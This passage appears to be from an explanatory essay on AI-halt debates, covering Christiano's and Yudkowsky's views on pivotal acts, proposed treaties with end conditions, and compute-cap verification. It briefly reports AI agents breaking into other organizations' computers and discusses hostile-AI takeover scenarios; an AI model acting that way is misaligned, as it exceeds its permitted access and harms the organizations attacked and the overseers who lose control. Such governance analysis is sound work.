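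Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, made a similar case in his 2022 response to "AGI Ruin". He thinks aligned AI systems could speed up safety research and demonstrate the danger convincingly. They could also take up resources and opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise use to grow. Each would reduce the risk somewhat, so no single act would have to be pivotal.

Christiano also points out that a company powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could dictate a new world order, and that governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard a covert takeover would be and how forcefully governments would respond. Ordinary political efforts might well fail, but Christiano gives them a much better chance than Yudkowsky does.

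Yudkowsky replies that AI systems weak enough to be safe cannot do enough to protect the world, and that governments often ignore obvious dangers. He once challenged people who hoped for a political solution to start by banning gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. That ought to be much easier than banning AGI.

Defenders also say a pivotal act could be limited. A group could destroy the world's GPUs and leave all other decisions to everyone else. But chip factories could make new GPUs within months, so the group would have to destroy the factories too or keep enough power to strike again, and it would probably not stop at one act.

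Events since 2022 give each side some support. OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training after AI agents broke into other organizations' computers, as Critch and Christiano might have hoped. But the pauses were voluntary, and OpenAI intended to resume. Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has turned to politics. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* ranks policy and communications above research and includes an international agreement among its goals.

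This is awkward for the proliferation argument, which includes the premise that agreements to abstain will not hold. Yudkowsky answers that not every country has to agree if enough powerful ones are willing to enforce a ban on the rest. He considers this a last resort and does not expect it to happen. But if such an alliance did form, the first holder of a safe AGI would not need to act alone.

### Treaties that could end

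Several recent proposals include conditions under which a ban would end:

- MIRI published a draft agreement in 2025 for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would restrict training and dangerous research until AI development could proceed safely, and people could keep using existing AI systems.
- *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while countries build institutions that can manage it.
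- A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, as well as strong public support.

These conditions would not guarantee that a ban ended at the right time. Scientists might never reach a consensus, and 20 years might be too short to solve the problem. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a useful precedent, took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Any member can leave with three months' notice. North Korea, the country other members most wanted to restrain, used this exit clause to announce its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

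An AI treaty could make it hard for one country to leave but easy for the members to end the ban together. For example, the ban could lapse every five years unless two-thirds of the members voted to renew it. That would protect against a permanent halt, but a political quarrel could end the ban too early.

Yudkowsky explains that under MIRI's draft, countries would gather the specialized chips into a limited number of data centres and use them only under international supervision. This would be much easier to reverse than burning GPUs, because the chips would still exist. For the same reason, a country that seized one of these data centres could quickly start training a dangerous AI.

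Verification is likely to become more intrusive over time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, countries would have to halve the cap on computing power every year. A cap of 10,000 chips would fall to about 10 after ten years, and to less than one after 14. Inspectors who began by visiting large data centres would then have to check ordinary computers, which is close to the surveillance Bostrom imagined. Restricting research on algorithms would delay this, but governments would then have to control what scientists study and publish.

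A short halt would need less surveillance and leave less time for anyone to entrench their power, but Yudkowsky's argument implies a halt lasting decades. Rendall and his co-authors see more promise in sharing safety research, which requires no force and could continue even if a treaty failed. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rivals have a similar reason to share ways of controlling AI, because no country benefits if another loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing would not stop a builder who ignored the advice, but if sharing turned out to be a mistake, people could correct it.
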